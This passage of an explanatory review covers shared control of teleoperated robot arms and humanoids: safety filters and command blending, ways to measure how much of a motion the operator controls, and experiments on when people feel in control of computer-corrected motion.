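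How the operator should respond to resistance depends on its cause. If the robot has guessed the wrong goal, pushing against it will lower its weight in many systems. If a safety filter is keeping the robot from hitting a wall, pushing harder achieves nothing, and the operator has to go around it.

The filter can also hide what the blend is doing. Suppose the robot's hand is already at a wall. The operator steers along the wall, while the robot's command points into it at the same speed. An equal blend heads diagonally into the wall, and the filter removes the inward component. The arm then moves in exactly the direction the operator chose, at half the speed, with no sign that the robot's command pointed elsewhere.

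Engineers can measure each layer's effect by logging the command before and after it. Comparing only the operator's command with the executed command shows the total change but not which layer caused it.

### Filters on teleoperated humanoids

Humanoids add more layers. In a typical set-up, the operator wears a headset and trackers, and software converts their posture into one the robot can adopt, a step called retargeting. Another controller then makes the robot follow that posture without falling over.

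Lee and colleagues placed a barrier filter between those two steps on TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall. The filter adjusts the speed of every joint to keep the joints within their limits, prevent the robot from hitting itself or nearby objects, and stop the hands from reaching too far from the shoulders. Since a real robot never follows its commands exactly, the filter also subtracts a fixed amount from the permitted approach speed. In the wall example, subtracting 0.02 metres per second would stop the hand 1 centimetre early.

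In simulation, the robot's parts were 20 percent heavier than its controller assumed. A plain barrier filter prevented about half of the collisions at every value of κ tested, and the commands jittered when κ was 30 per second or higher. With the strongest version of the extra term, there were no collisions for κ up to 30 per second. On the real robot, a person moved paper cups past an obstacle. One setting kept the hand outside the padded zone on all four approaches, while a looser setting let it in by up to 8 centimetres on all three of its approaches.

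Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, filtered the arm commands of a Unitree G1 humanoid in front of two wall-mounted switches that carried no current. The operator chooses one switch as the target, and the filter keeps the tool at least 5 centimetres from the other switch and the wall. A barrier filter alone would keep removing the inward part of the command as long as the operator pushed. Liu and colleagues therefore added a latched override, which returns the arm to its starting pose if the tool is at the boundary and the command still points inward. The arm then waits for the operator to authorise it again.

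In 12 rounds, the operator deliberately steered toward the wrong switch every time but never triggered it, and operated the target switch ten times. The filter changed 8.45 percent of eligible commands when the robot stood in one position and 26.78 percent when it stood closer to the wall. The same filter can therefore leave an operator with very different amounts of control depending on where the robot stands.

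In one round the arm froze for 61 seconds because the tool had moved past the edge of the box that represented the other switch. The software could no longer calculate a valid safety condition, so it held the arm still until the operator asked for a manual return. Liu and colleagues later reproduced the fault by replaying the recorded poses. Their headset panel shows the filter's state with separate labels for an obstacle correction, a limit of the arm itself, a return and a wait. The labels address much of the uncertainty about which layer is acting, but the operator can't tell from "waiting" what would end the wait.

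### Limits and learned controllers

Some changes keep the arm within its joint and speed limits rather than away from obstacles. Liu and colleagues capped each arm joint at 1.5 radians per second, and in about 10 percent of the cycles that produced a command, clipping to the joint and speed limits was the only change. Clipping can change the hand's direction as well as its speed. If a motion needs one joint to turn at 3 radians per second and another at 1, capping the first at 1.5 changes the ratio between them, and the hand leaves the line the operator asked for. Slowing both joints by the same proportion would keep the hand on that line, but the total change in joint speeds would be larger.

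Many humanoids also use a learned whole-body controller, a neural network trained by trial and error to follow a reference posture while keeping the robot balanced. Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) showed in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* that such a network can turn a safe request into an unsafe motion. In simulation, a reference in which the arms crossed made the robot collide with itself in about 38 percent of frames. Filtering the reference before it reached the network reduced this to about 8 percent, with some collisions remaining because the network overshot the safe posture. Filtering the network's output reduced it to about 1 percent or less, and using both filters nearly eliminated the collisions. With both filters, the operator's command passes through retargeting, a filter, the network and another filter, each of which can alter it.

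The network and the filter can also work against each other. Mohnot and colleagues had a G1 robot reach along a preset path that ran into a protected zone around a basketball. The filter held the hand back, the network responded to the growing error by reaching again, and the robot began to thrash. Operators hit the emergency stop in five of ten trials. After further training with the filter on and information about the obstacle, the same network completed all ten trials. A second network needed no emergency stops either way.

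That training shifts some of the correction from the filter into the network. In simulation, the first network needed 59 percent less correction from the filter than with training that only left the filter on, but its average distance from the requested posture rose from 3.8 to 4.3 centimetres. A low level of correction from the filter is therefore poor evidence that the robot is doing what the operator asked.

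### What "minimal" means

Engineers often describe barrier filters as minimally invasive. The mathematical meaning is that, among all commands u that satisfy the safety conditions, the filter chooses the one that minimises

‖u − u₀‖²

where u₀ is the command that reaches the filter. If u₀ is already safe, the answer is u₀ and nothing changes. Otherwise the change is the smallest possible, given the designer's way of measuring size.

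Lee's and Liu's filters measure the change to the operator's command in joint speeds and weight every joint equally. An extra 0.1 radians per second at the shoulder moves a hand 70 centimetres away by 7 centimetres per second, while the same change at the wrist moves the tip of a 10-centimetre tool by only 1 centimetre per second. These changes look very different to the person steering the tool. Morton and colleagues instead weight changes by their effect on the hands, feet, balance and posture. When they left this weighting out, the filter could add unwanted motion at the edge of the safe set.

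The formula also measures change from the command the filter receives, which after blending is no longer the operator's. In the pole example, the operator's command would have passed the pole safely on the left, so the filter would not have changed it. But the filter receives the blended command, which heads straight at the pole, and the closest safe command is to slow down and stop.

The filter also minimises the change to the command at each instant, while a person cares about the whole movement. A small sidestep early on would have taken the hand around the wide box, but the filter stops it in front of the box instead. Morton and colleagues describe a humanoid that must pass under a bar by crouching or leaning back, but leaning back makes it unstable. The filter can't compare the two postures, so they leave that choice to the operator.

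A last-resort filter changes the fewest commands, so engineers call it least restrictive, but when it intervenes, it replaces the whole command. Hobbs and colleagues list the number of activations and the size of the change as separate measures.

The designers of the F-16 system based their standard for nuisance recoveries on pilots' judgement. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. That test suits a filter that rarely acts and takes over completely, but it is harder to apply to one that trims a quarter of an operator's commands, because the operator may have wanted the motion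 that the filter removed.

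## How can the operator's share of the motion be measured?

Engineers use four main measures of how much software contributes to a motion. One is α, the weight that a blending system already calculates for the robot's command. The other three compare the operator's command with the executed command, so they also work for safety filters, which have no such weight.

Collier and colleagues use the disagreement angle, which is the angle between the direction the operator commanded and the direction executed. If u is the operator command and a is the executed command, the angle is

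θ = arctan2(|a × u|, a · u)

Oh and colleagues argue that control is a matter of degree, so the amount of intervention matters more than whether any takes place. They measure input modification, ‖u − a‖, the size of the whole difference between the two commands, including any difference in speed. Intervention time is the fraction of time during which software changes the command by any amount.

In the earlier example of a blend, the operator pushes straight forward, (1, 0), and the arm executes (0.76, 0.48). The difference between the two is (0.24, −0.48), with a length of about 0.54. The table gives all four measures for that example, for a robot that commands a stop, and for a robot that commands the same motion as the operator.

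| Robot's command | Executed command | Robot's weight | Disagreement angle | Input modification | Command changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.76, 0.48) | 0.6 | 32° | 0.54 | yes |
| (0, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.6 | 0° | 0.60 | yes |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0° | 0 | no |

When the robot commands a stop, the arm loses 60 percent of its speed but the angle stays at zero. Missing this slowdown matters less in the Collier system, where the stick sets the speed except close to the goal. The angle also has no meaning when the operator isn't pushing the stick, even if the arm is moving.

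Intervention time suits filters better than blends, because a blend changes nearly every command at least slightly. Even for filters, it should be reported with the size of the changes. In the racing study, the filter that intervened for more of the time made smaller changes. *SARI* (2022) offers two measures that are more useful for blends. One is the fraction of time in which the person gives any input, and the other is the fraction in which the person's and the robot's actions point in opposite directions.

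When the robot also commands (1, 0), the angle and the modification both fall to zero, while the weight stays at 0.6. In such a blend, the modification equals α times the distance between the two commands, so it is zero at any weight when the commands are identical. The executed motion then does not show who produced it. If an assistant always guessed the operator's command correctly, both measures would be zero, as they would be with no assistant.

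### What if the operator had let go?

The operator's share can be separated from the robot's, even when their commands agree, by testing what the arm would have done if the operator had let go or commanded something else. Suppose both commands are (1, 0) and α is 0.6. A plain blend, the Collier system and the system built by Zhou and colleagues would all move the arm forward at full speed. If the operator then lets go, the plain blend keeps the arm moving at 60 percent of full speed, the Collier system stops it, and the Zhou system, which gives the robot full weight when the input ends, keeps it at full speed.

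The answer also depends on which alternative input one considers. If the operator pushes left instead of letting go, the plain blend executes (0.6, 0.4), only 34 degrees to the left. In the Collier system at a weight of 1, letting go stops the arm but pushing left does not change its direction, so a single counterfactual can make the operator's share look total or negligible.

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, developed a counterfactual measure for people and machines that move through the same space. It measures how much one agent's actual movement, compared with the movement that norms would lead people to expect, reduces the range of accelerations the other can choose without a collision. Suppose 80 percent of a pedestrian's possible accelerations would be safe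 if a robot held its course as expected, but only 60 percent are safe when it cuts across. The robot's causal responsibility for the pedestrian's path is then (80 − 60)/80, or 0.25.

That measure assumes that each party has its own body and path. An operator and an assistant move the same arm, but a similar calculation is possible for a blend. If the operator can command any velocity up to full speed, the possible commands form a circle. With α fixed at 0.6, the operator can vary the executed velocity only within a circle 40 percent as wide, which has 16 percent of the area. The operator's range stays at 16 percent even when the two commands agree.

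Sometimes neither party's action is decisive, as when an operator stops the arm in front of a vase at the same moment that the filter would have stopped it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an existing model that gives each party a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that party's action decisive. Switching off the filter would make the operator's stop decisive, so N is 1 and the operator's responsibility is one half. Douer and Meyer object that this model scores a single known event, while designers need an average over events that have not happened yet.

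### Why replaying a log misleads

Replaying the recorded stick inputs on a simulated arm with the assistance off is an imperfect counterfactual test, because the operator was already reacting to the assistance when they made those inputs.

Suppose the operator wants to go straight ahead, while the robot commands (0.6, 0.8) with a weight of 0.5. The operator learns to push (0.6, −0.8), which cancels the sideways pull so that the arm moves straight ahead. In the replay, the same input sends the arm 53 degrees to the right. This makes it look as if the robot corrected a badly aimed reach, when the operator aimed to the right because of the robot's pull. The disagreement angle is also misleading, because it is 53 degrees even though the arm moved in exactly the direction the operator wanted.

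Replay can also make a capable operator look passive. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), an earlier paper on Javdani and colleagues' method, describes people who changed their strategy to exploit the constant help, giving only the small amount of input needed to guide the robot to the right goal. Replayed without help, those inputs might barely move the arm, but the same people would have pushed harder if the arm had not responded.

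A live comparison avoids this problem because operators can adapt to what the machine is actually doing. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), 16 people flew a simulated spacecraft with either a trained copilot or a placebo that left their commands unchanged, without knowing which they had. The copilot raised their success rate and reduced crashes. However, this method measures an average effect over many attempts and can't show who was responsible for a particular movement.

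### A measure from information theory

Douer and Meyer propose a measure based on how well someone who knew everything the automation did could predict the outcome. The less predictable the outcome remains, the more the human must have contributed. They express unpredictability as entropy, H, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If Z is the outcome and Y is everything the automation sensed, inferred and chose, the human's responsibility is

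R = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the entropy of the outcome given Y. The fraction equals 1 if the outcome is independent of the automation and 0 if the automation fully determines it.

Suppose a warning light flags half of the items on a production line as faulty. A worker rejects 90 percent of the flagged items and accepts 90 percent of the others. Each decision is as unpredictable as a coin toss to someone who can't see the light, so it has 1 bit of entropy. Seeing the light reduces the entropy to 0.47 bits. The worker's responsibility is therefore 47 percent, even though the worker overrules the light only 10 percent of the time.

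The measure counts only what the human adds beyond the automation. A worker scores zero if they inspect every item carefully but always reach the decision the light recommends, so this measure also misses the human's work when the two agree. A worker who always does the opposite of what the light recommends scores zero too, because those decisions are just as predictable from the light.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the measure with people's own ratings of their responsibility. Sixty students played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was faulty, with a red or green light as advice. The lengths were easy to tell apart for half of the students and hard for the rest. Everyone worked with both an accurate and a less accurate advice system. The predicted values below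 assume that people use the advice as well as possible, while the measured values come from the students' actual choices. The ratings run from 1 to 7, with 7 the most responsibility.

| Person's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted | Measured | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

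The ratings put the four situations in the same order as the measured values, which suggests that people had a fair idea of their relative contribution. Their largest error was in using the advice. People with low accuracy should have relied mostly on the accurate system, but they kept 46 percent of the responsibility instead of 12 percent. They would have done better by always following the light.

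Douer and Meyer also found that the ratings were linked most strongly to how good people thought the system was, and less strongly to their actual contribution. In this experiment, a better system also left less for the person to contribute, so judging by either one would have put the ratings in roughly the right order. With a robot that is very capable but rarely intervenes, people who judge by its ability might underestimate their own share.

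The measure is hard to apply to a robot arm because Douer and Meyer designed it for choices between a few distinct options. Their model ignores timing and assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently. In a blend, the weight can change several-fold during one reach, and the operator adapts as it changes.

Continuous motion adds a mathematical problem, because the operator's calculated responsibility depends on how finely an engineer divides the positions. Suppose the end point of a reach follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, but only 1 centimetre for someone who knows the robot's commands. If the engineer sorts the end points into 1-centimetre steps, the operator's responsibility is about 40 percent. With 1-millimetre steps, it is about 60 percent for the same movements.

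### Measuring the felt share

Most researchers measure how much control people feel they have by asking them. After a reach, Collier and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". Another statement was about whether the arm moved as the person wanted, as if obeying their will. A participant could agree with the second statement but not the first, since a robot that guesses well may do what a person wants without much control from that person. Similarly, a driver with no assistance could, after a skid, agree with the racing study's statement "There were times when the vehicle wasn't doing what I wanted".

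Operators rate their control after the movement, and a single number covers the whole movement, during which the robot's share may have changed a great deal. Falcone (2026), in *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator*, also points out that expectation and suggestion can affect answers to questionnaires about whether a device feels like part of the body. They can affect ratings of control in the same way. Oh and colleagues partly addressed this by telling all drivers, including those who would get no AI assistance, that they might receive it.

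People may also base ratings on something other than their share of the control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), drivers' comments suggested that their sense of responsibility depended less on the control mode than on the demands of the situation and how they understood their role. People may also confuse their share with effort, since an operator can have a small share of the motion and still find the job exhausting. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) therefore uses one measure for how the system divides subtasks between operator and robot, and a separate questionnaire for workload.

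Comparing two attempts takes a simpler judgement than rating them. Collier and colleagues had people pick up the same can twice, with the weight given to the robot's input differing by 0 to 0.4 between attempts. People then said which attempt had more assistance, or whether the two were equal. This method shows how small a difference people can detect, but not how large they think the robot's share is. People may also answer wrongly because they steered along the robot's planned path, which left no difference to notice.

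When people cause an effect, they tend to judge the interval between their action and the effect as shorter than it was. This is called intentional binding. In a test, participants act, something moves after a short delay, and they estimate the delay. Researchers use these estimates to study the implicit feeling of agency without asking about control, while ratings capture an explicit judgement. The method works well for a button press, but holding a joystick forward for four seconds provides no obvious moment to time. Stopping to ask for an estimate also interrupts the task.

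Implicit and explicit measures don't always agree. Falcone cites a study in which matching what people saw with what they felt changed their ratings of ownership but had little effect on measures of where they felt their hand was.

A robot cannot use ratings or intentional binding to measure how much control the operator feels at a given moment. Collier and colleagues suggest using the disagreement angle instead, based on a theory that the feeling of agency weakens when an outcome differs noticeably from what the person expected. They propose the angle as a measure of the implicit feeling only, but their evidence is that it varied with people's ratings, which capture the explicit judgement. Comparing the angle with intentional binding would be a more direct test.

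### Why logs should keep both commands

Many robot policies learn from human corrections. The robot works on its own until a person sees a mistake and steps in, and engineers then train the policy on the correction. In a common version, the person has full control while correcting. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead blends the person's command with the policy's, executes the result and trains the policy on that blended action.

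The policy's weight in the blend falls when its command diverges from the operator's, when the scene looks unlike the training data, and when the operator pushes harder. If the commands agree perfectly and the policy is fully confident, the policy's target weight is 0.78 when the operator pushes at 30 percent of full strength, 0.25 at half strength, and almost zero at full strength. The system calculates separate weights for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so the operator can have three different shares at once.

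During corrections, the robot's weight in the blended command averaged 0.50 for trained demonstrators and 0.57 for novices, so the policy being corrected supplied about half of the command. In a log of only the executed commands, these would look like human corrections.

The blended data produced better policies. After five rounds of training on data from the trained demonstrators, the robot put a can away in a cupboard in 70 percent of attempts, compared with 40 percent when the person had full control during corrections. Smith and colleagues also tried executing the blend but training only on the human's part of it. In a simulated coffee-making task, success rates over three rounds were 0, 5 and 23 percent with this method, compared with 8, 15 and 27 percent for training on the blend. The final 4-point gap is small, since results for the blend varied by about as much between training runs.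 This comparison requires a record of the human's commands.

Smith and colleagues also used the two commands to measure how quickly people regained control. They timed how long the executed motion took to come within 20 percent of the direction and speed the person asked for. The median was 0.20 seconds with their blend and 1.15 seconds with a fixed 50/50 blend. In a fixed equal blend, the executed motion can match the person's command that closely only if the two commands have become similar. The delay with the fixed blend may therefore partly reflect how long the policy's command took to move toward the person's, or the person's toward the policy's. Distinguishing the two requires a log of both commands.

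An engineer who has both commands and the blended result can usually recover the robot's weight by dividing the input modification by the distance between the two commands. In the first row of the table, that is 0.54 divided by 0.89, or about 0.6. When the commands are identical, this becomes zero divided by zero, so the log has to record the weight as well.

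## When do people feel in control of motion a computer corrected?

Operators can't feel through the controls how much weight a blend gives the robot's input, so their sense of control has to come from other evidence. Psychologists give two main accounts of that evidence. In one, people compare the motion they see with the motion they expected, so a correction should make them feel less in control. In the other, people infer from the outcome whether they were in control, so a correction that improves the outcome can make them feel more in control.

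### Comparison and inference

In the comparator account, the brain uses each command it sends to the muscles to predict what the person is about to see and feel, then compares the prediction with what they actually see and feel. The person feels in control when the two match and less so when they differ. Someone who taps a key twice to turn a dot by 20 degrees feels in control if the dot turns 20 degrees at once, less so if it turns half a second later, and less still if it carries straight on. Sato and Yasuda, in *Illusion of sense of self-agency*, argue that the sense of agency depends largely on the size of the discrepancy between prediction and result.

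On the inference account, people can feel in control without predicting the movement. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) describe a version for tasks with a goal in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*. People in control of something usually get it where they want it, so a person who gets it there concludes that they were in control. This conclusion can be wrong, because good computer assistance would also have got it there.

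*Virtual Co-Embodiment* (Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues, 2020) summarises a more general account by the psychologist Daniel Wegner, in which people feel that they caused an action if they intended it beforehand, the action matches the intention, and nothing else seems a more likely cause. When an assistant correctly guesses the operator's goal, the first two conditions are met. If it also works silently, the operator has little reason to think of another cause.

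Classic experiments show that people can badly misjudge how their own hand is moving. In one by Nielsen, people repeatedly drew a straight line toward a point. After some repetitions, the experimenter secretly inserted a mirror that showed them another person's hand, which they took for their own. When that hand drew a curve, they moved their own hand the opposite way to compensate. In 1998, Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod had people draw lines with the hand out of sight while a computer bent the line on the screen. People corrected for the bend with little awareness of how their hand had really moved. An operator who steers right to cancel a robot's pull to the left is making a similar correction, and these results suggest that the operator could do so without knowing it.

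Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had a participant and an experimenter move one cursor together. When participants heard a relevant word beforehand, they tended to feel that they had moved the cursor, even though the experimenter was controlling it.

Cue integration theory joins the two accounts. James Moore and Paul Fletcher proposed that people use both kinds of evidence and give more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time. In its simplest mathematical form, this is a weighted average:

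felt control = (r₁ × C₁ + r₂ × C₂) / (r₁ + r₂)

Here C₁ is the amount of control suggested by the comparison, C₂ is the amount suggested by the outcome, and r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. Suppose C₁ is 0.5 and C₂, after a good outcome, is 0.9. Felt control is 0.58 if the comparison is four times as reliable as the outcome, and 0.82 if the reverse is true. The theory therefore predicts that helpful software will raise felt control mainly where people have trouble matching their commands to the motion they see.

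### Commands that silently disappear

Wen and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 17 students, who used two arrow keys to steer a dot across a screen. The dot moved at 12.4 centimetres per second, and each tap turned it by 10 degrees. The students had to get it into a 3-centimetre square in one corner as quickly as possible. On each trial the dot responded to the keys after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds.

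On half the trials, the software executed every command. On the other half, it ignored any command that would turn the dot away from the square, provided the dot was already heading within 90 degrees of the square. The experimenters told the students only that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control. After each of the 60 trials, the students rated their control over the dot from 1 to 9.

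| Delay | Commands ignored | Time to reach the square, with help | Felt control, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | no detectable difference | no detectable difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | shorter | higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | shorter | higher |

At the longest delay, the software discarded half of the students' commands, and they felt more in control. Only one of the 17 noticed that many commands had no effect while the dot was moving toward the square.

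A statistical model of the ratings linked the computer's help to felt control only through better performance, but it linked delay to lower felt control both directly and through worse performance. With help at a 400-millisecond delay, the students performed about as well as they did without help at 100 milliseconds, but they felt less in control. The model can't prove that performance caused the ratings, because Wen and colleagues measured both without manipulating either.

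Whether the students were mistaken depends on what they took control to mean. Most of the ignored commands were slips, so the dot moved more as the students wanted, even though fewer of their key presses took effect. A higher rating was reasonable if a student was rating how well the motion matched what they wanted, but not if they were rating whether their key presses took effect.

The result at 100 milliseconds is harder to explain. At that delay people should be able to compare each press with each turn, and nearly a third of the presses did nothing, yet they did not feel less in control. One explanation is that people chasing a target don't check every press. A follow-up, *The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency*, supports this. Wen, Yamashita and Asama used almost the same task, but told participants that the dot might respond late or not at all.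 They asked participants to report any delay and to give lower ratings whenever some key presses had not worked.

The software again ignored about 32 percent of commands. This time participants felt less in control with help than without it at delays of 0, 80, 160 and 320 milliseconds, and about the same at 240, 400 and 480. More than half of them noticed that commands sometimes failed while the dot was heading for the square. So the same silent help can raise or lower felt control, depending partly on what people are watching for. But the instructions also changed what the ratings meant, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

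Success affected people's perceptions as well as their ratings. At 480 milliseconds, participants in the follow-up reported the delay less often when they had help. In a second experiment without any target, the software ignored 32 percent of commands at random. Participants reported delays more often at most of the shorter intervals and felt less in control at all of them.

Assistance may make people feel more in control even when they know about it. Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) repeated the test with people who knew about the assistance, and these participants also felt more in control with it. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, describe this as a replication by a separate group. A person who knows about the assistance must still guess which of the last few turns it changed.

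### How much help can people absorb?

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of help in small steps. Participants used a joystick to keep a thin cursor at the centre of a wide bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. The software reduced the cursor's distance from the centre by a set percentage. At 90 percent automation, if the joystick called for a position 100 pixels off centre, the cursor appeared 10 pixels off. This is a blend of positions in which the robot's command is always exactly right and has a weight of 0.9.

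Ueda and colleagues ran two experiments with 30 people each, without telling them about the automation. Participants felt more in control at 33 percent automation than under manual control. At 66, 80, 85 and 90 percent, their sense of control did not differ detectably from manual control, even though at 90 percent only a tenth of their own error remained on the screen. At 95 and 100 percent, they felt less in control than under manual control. Ueda and colleagues say that automation enhanced the sense of agency until it passed 90 percent, but they found an increase over manual control only at 33 percent.

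Two features of the task helped to hide the software's share. The cursor was invisible for the first five seconds of each trial, because under full automation participants would otherwise have seen it start before they moved the joystick. It also disappeared if they stopped moving the joystick for more than a second. Participants therefore could not let go and see what happened, which is the most informative test of their own control and one that the operator of a real arm can usually run.

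In the recordings that Ueda and colleagues show, the joystick strayed further from the bar as automation increased, because a cursor that shows a tenth of the error gives people a tenth of the signal they need to correct it. In a later analysis, people felt less in control when the gap between the joystick's position and the visible cursor was larger, which fits the comparator account. With a modest gap, people can still believe that they are tracking well, but at 95 percent automation the cursor is too accurate for them to believe that the tracking is their own.

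The 90 percent figure probably doesn't carry over to other tasks or measures. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reviews an experiment in which a computer helped people steer a mouse pointer to a target. The experiment measured agency through intentional binding, using time estimates instead of ratings. Binding held up with mild help but fell with medium and high levels of help. Ueda and colleagues expect the turning point to come later for machines that respond slowly, such as a tanker ship, because operators can't predict the motion well enough to notice that it is wrong.

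### Sharing an arm with another person

Fribourg and colleagues replaced the software with a second human. Twelve pairs of men wore virtual-reality headsets, and both men in a pair saw the same virtual body from a first-person view. They knew that they shared control of its right hand, whose position was a weighted average of the positions of their own right hands. Each man's weight was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and his partner had the rest.

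They reached for one of four spheres. In the free task, each man chose a sphere without consulting the other. In the target task, the system highlighted the same sphere for both. In the trajectory task, they also had to follow a marked path to it. After each reach, which took about three seconds, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt in control. Fribourg and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratings for each task, which gives these values:

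| Task | No control | Half control | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 1.77 | 4.21 | 6.64 |
| Same target | 2.94 | 4.84 | 6.73 |
| Same target and path | 2.49 | 4.71 | 6.93 |

Participants' ratings of their control closely followed their actual control, and the weight given to their input accounted for 65 to 83 percent of the variation in ratings. Participants with no influence on the arm still overrated their control. Compared with the lowest possible rating of 1, their ratings were too high by about a third of the scale when their partner was reaching for the same sphere, and by about an eighth when each chose freely. One participant said of the best reaches, "I wondered if it was actually me who had moved the arm."

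A shared target also makes two people move alike. In the free task, the virtual hand was further from the participant's own hand at every weight below 100 percent, and ratings were lower when that distance was larger. The higher ratings for a shared target could therefore come from the common goal, the smaller distance, or both. Fribourg and colleagues offer both explanations, but their design can't separate them.

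The men who believed more strongly that events in their lives follow from their own actions were more sensitive to changes in the weight, and they gave lower ratings when they had little or no control. Fribourg and colleagues had expected such people to feel more in control, and they advise caution about the result.

These ratings fell steadily as the partner's weight rose, whereas in Ueda's task they barely changed until 95 percent. One reason may be that giving the partner more weight brought little benefit. In the two tasks with a shared target, pairs took about as long at every division of control, so people had no improvement to credit to themselves. Ueda's participants lost influence too, but they saw their tracking keep improving. The men in the headsets could also feel that their own hand was not where they saw the virtual one.

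How much control people feel also depends on what they have tried before. In their review, Wen, Kuroki and Asama describe an experiment in which people learned a new motor skill either alone or with a partner. Those who began alone felt no loss of control when a partner joined them, but those who began with a partner felt much more in control when they continued alone, although they performed no better. An operator who has only used an assisted arm may likewise not know how much control they are missing.

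### When the body offers no comparison

Some people steer assistive devices with brain signals, so they have no moving hand to compare with the result. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) trained 15 people to move a cursor by imagining clasping their left or right hand. Scalp electrodes recorded the brain activity, and a computer classified it as left or right. On each trial, an arrow showed which way to move the cursor, and afterwards participants answered yes or no to a statement that they had felt in control of it.

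In the first of two studies, people said yes 84 percent of the time when the cursor followed the decoded signal without added delay. The share fell to 58 percent with a delay of 3.75 seconds, and to between 20 and 34 percent when the computer reversed the direction. So far, these results fit the comparator account.

However, the answers on individual trials depended on whether the cursor went where the arrow pointed. People were about as likely to say yes as no when the cursor moved in the arrow's direction between 62 and 68 percent of the time, whether the computer followed the signal or reversed it. When a participant's brain signal was wrong and the reversal corrected it, the participant tended to claim the movement as their own. How well participants had produced the correct signal explained less than 0.1 percent of the remaining variation.

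In both studies, Evans and colleagues also ran trials in which the cursor moved at random. Participants said they had controlled it on 39 percent of these trials, but individuals differed greatly. They again said yes mostly when the cursor happened to go the right way.

All 15 participants were beginners using a noisy signal, and skilled users might learn to tell their own movements from the computer's. Until they do, a blend that corrects a brain-controlled arm toward the right object could take over most of the motion without greatly reducing the user's sense of control.

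### Automation that lowers the sense of control

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, found the opposite of what Wen and colleagues later reported. Thirteen people supervised an aircraft in a simulator and had to change its heading when another aircraft appeared on its path. At the lowest of four levels of automation, the participant chose the new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level, the software chose the heading. At the third, it also entered the heading, and at the fourth it engaged it too, so the participant only watched.

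After each block of nine trials, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The ratings fell with each increase in automation. Participants also estimated the time between the engagement and a message showing whether the conflict was over. These estimates grew longer with each increase, which means that intentional binding weakened. At three of the four levels, participants pressed the same button to produce the same kind of message, so losing the earlier steps of the task was enough to change how long the wait seemed.

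This automation visibly took over whole steps, so participants did not have to work out who had done what. It also took the decision away from them. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) argue in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* that the sense of agency depends partly on what happens before an action, and they cite an experiment in which people felt more agency when they had more options to choose from. In the dot and joystick tasks, participants decided where to steer throughout, and the software changed only the result.

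Rating scales can exaggerate such differences. Wen, Kuroki and Asama warn that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they feel equally in control in all of them. Berberian's four levels were obvious to participants. The time estimates are less prone to this bias, and they show the same trend.

Help with continuous steering can also make people feel less in control if they notice it. Wen, Kuroki and Asama describe a driving-simulator study in which the system steered only when the car left the road. Drivers felt less in control than in manual driving, probably because they could easily tell when the system had steered.

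### Forces on the hand

The software in those experiments changed what people saw. *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (Endo, Fröhner and colleagues, 2020) tested pushing the hand instead. Twenty-two people moved a handle to one of three targets. In some blocks of trials, the handle pushed their hand toward either the right target or a wrong one. The push lasted about 300 milliseconds and peaked at 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water.

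People rated how much they agreed that they had been in control, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76 with no push, 0.68 with a correct push and 0.56 with a wrong one, and only the difference between no push and a wrong push was statistically clear. Correct help therefore did not raise the average rating above that for no help. Endo and colleagues emphasise that people felt more agency when the device helped them correctly, but they are comparing correct help with a push toward the wrong target.

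The participants supplied 77 percent of the force that moved the handle when the push was correct and 80 percent when it was wrong, so they contributed slightly less in the condition where they tended to feel more in control. Binding was also weakest with the wrong push when the cursor's delay was 300 or 500 milliseconds, but not when it was 700.

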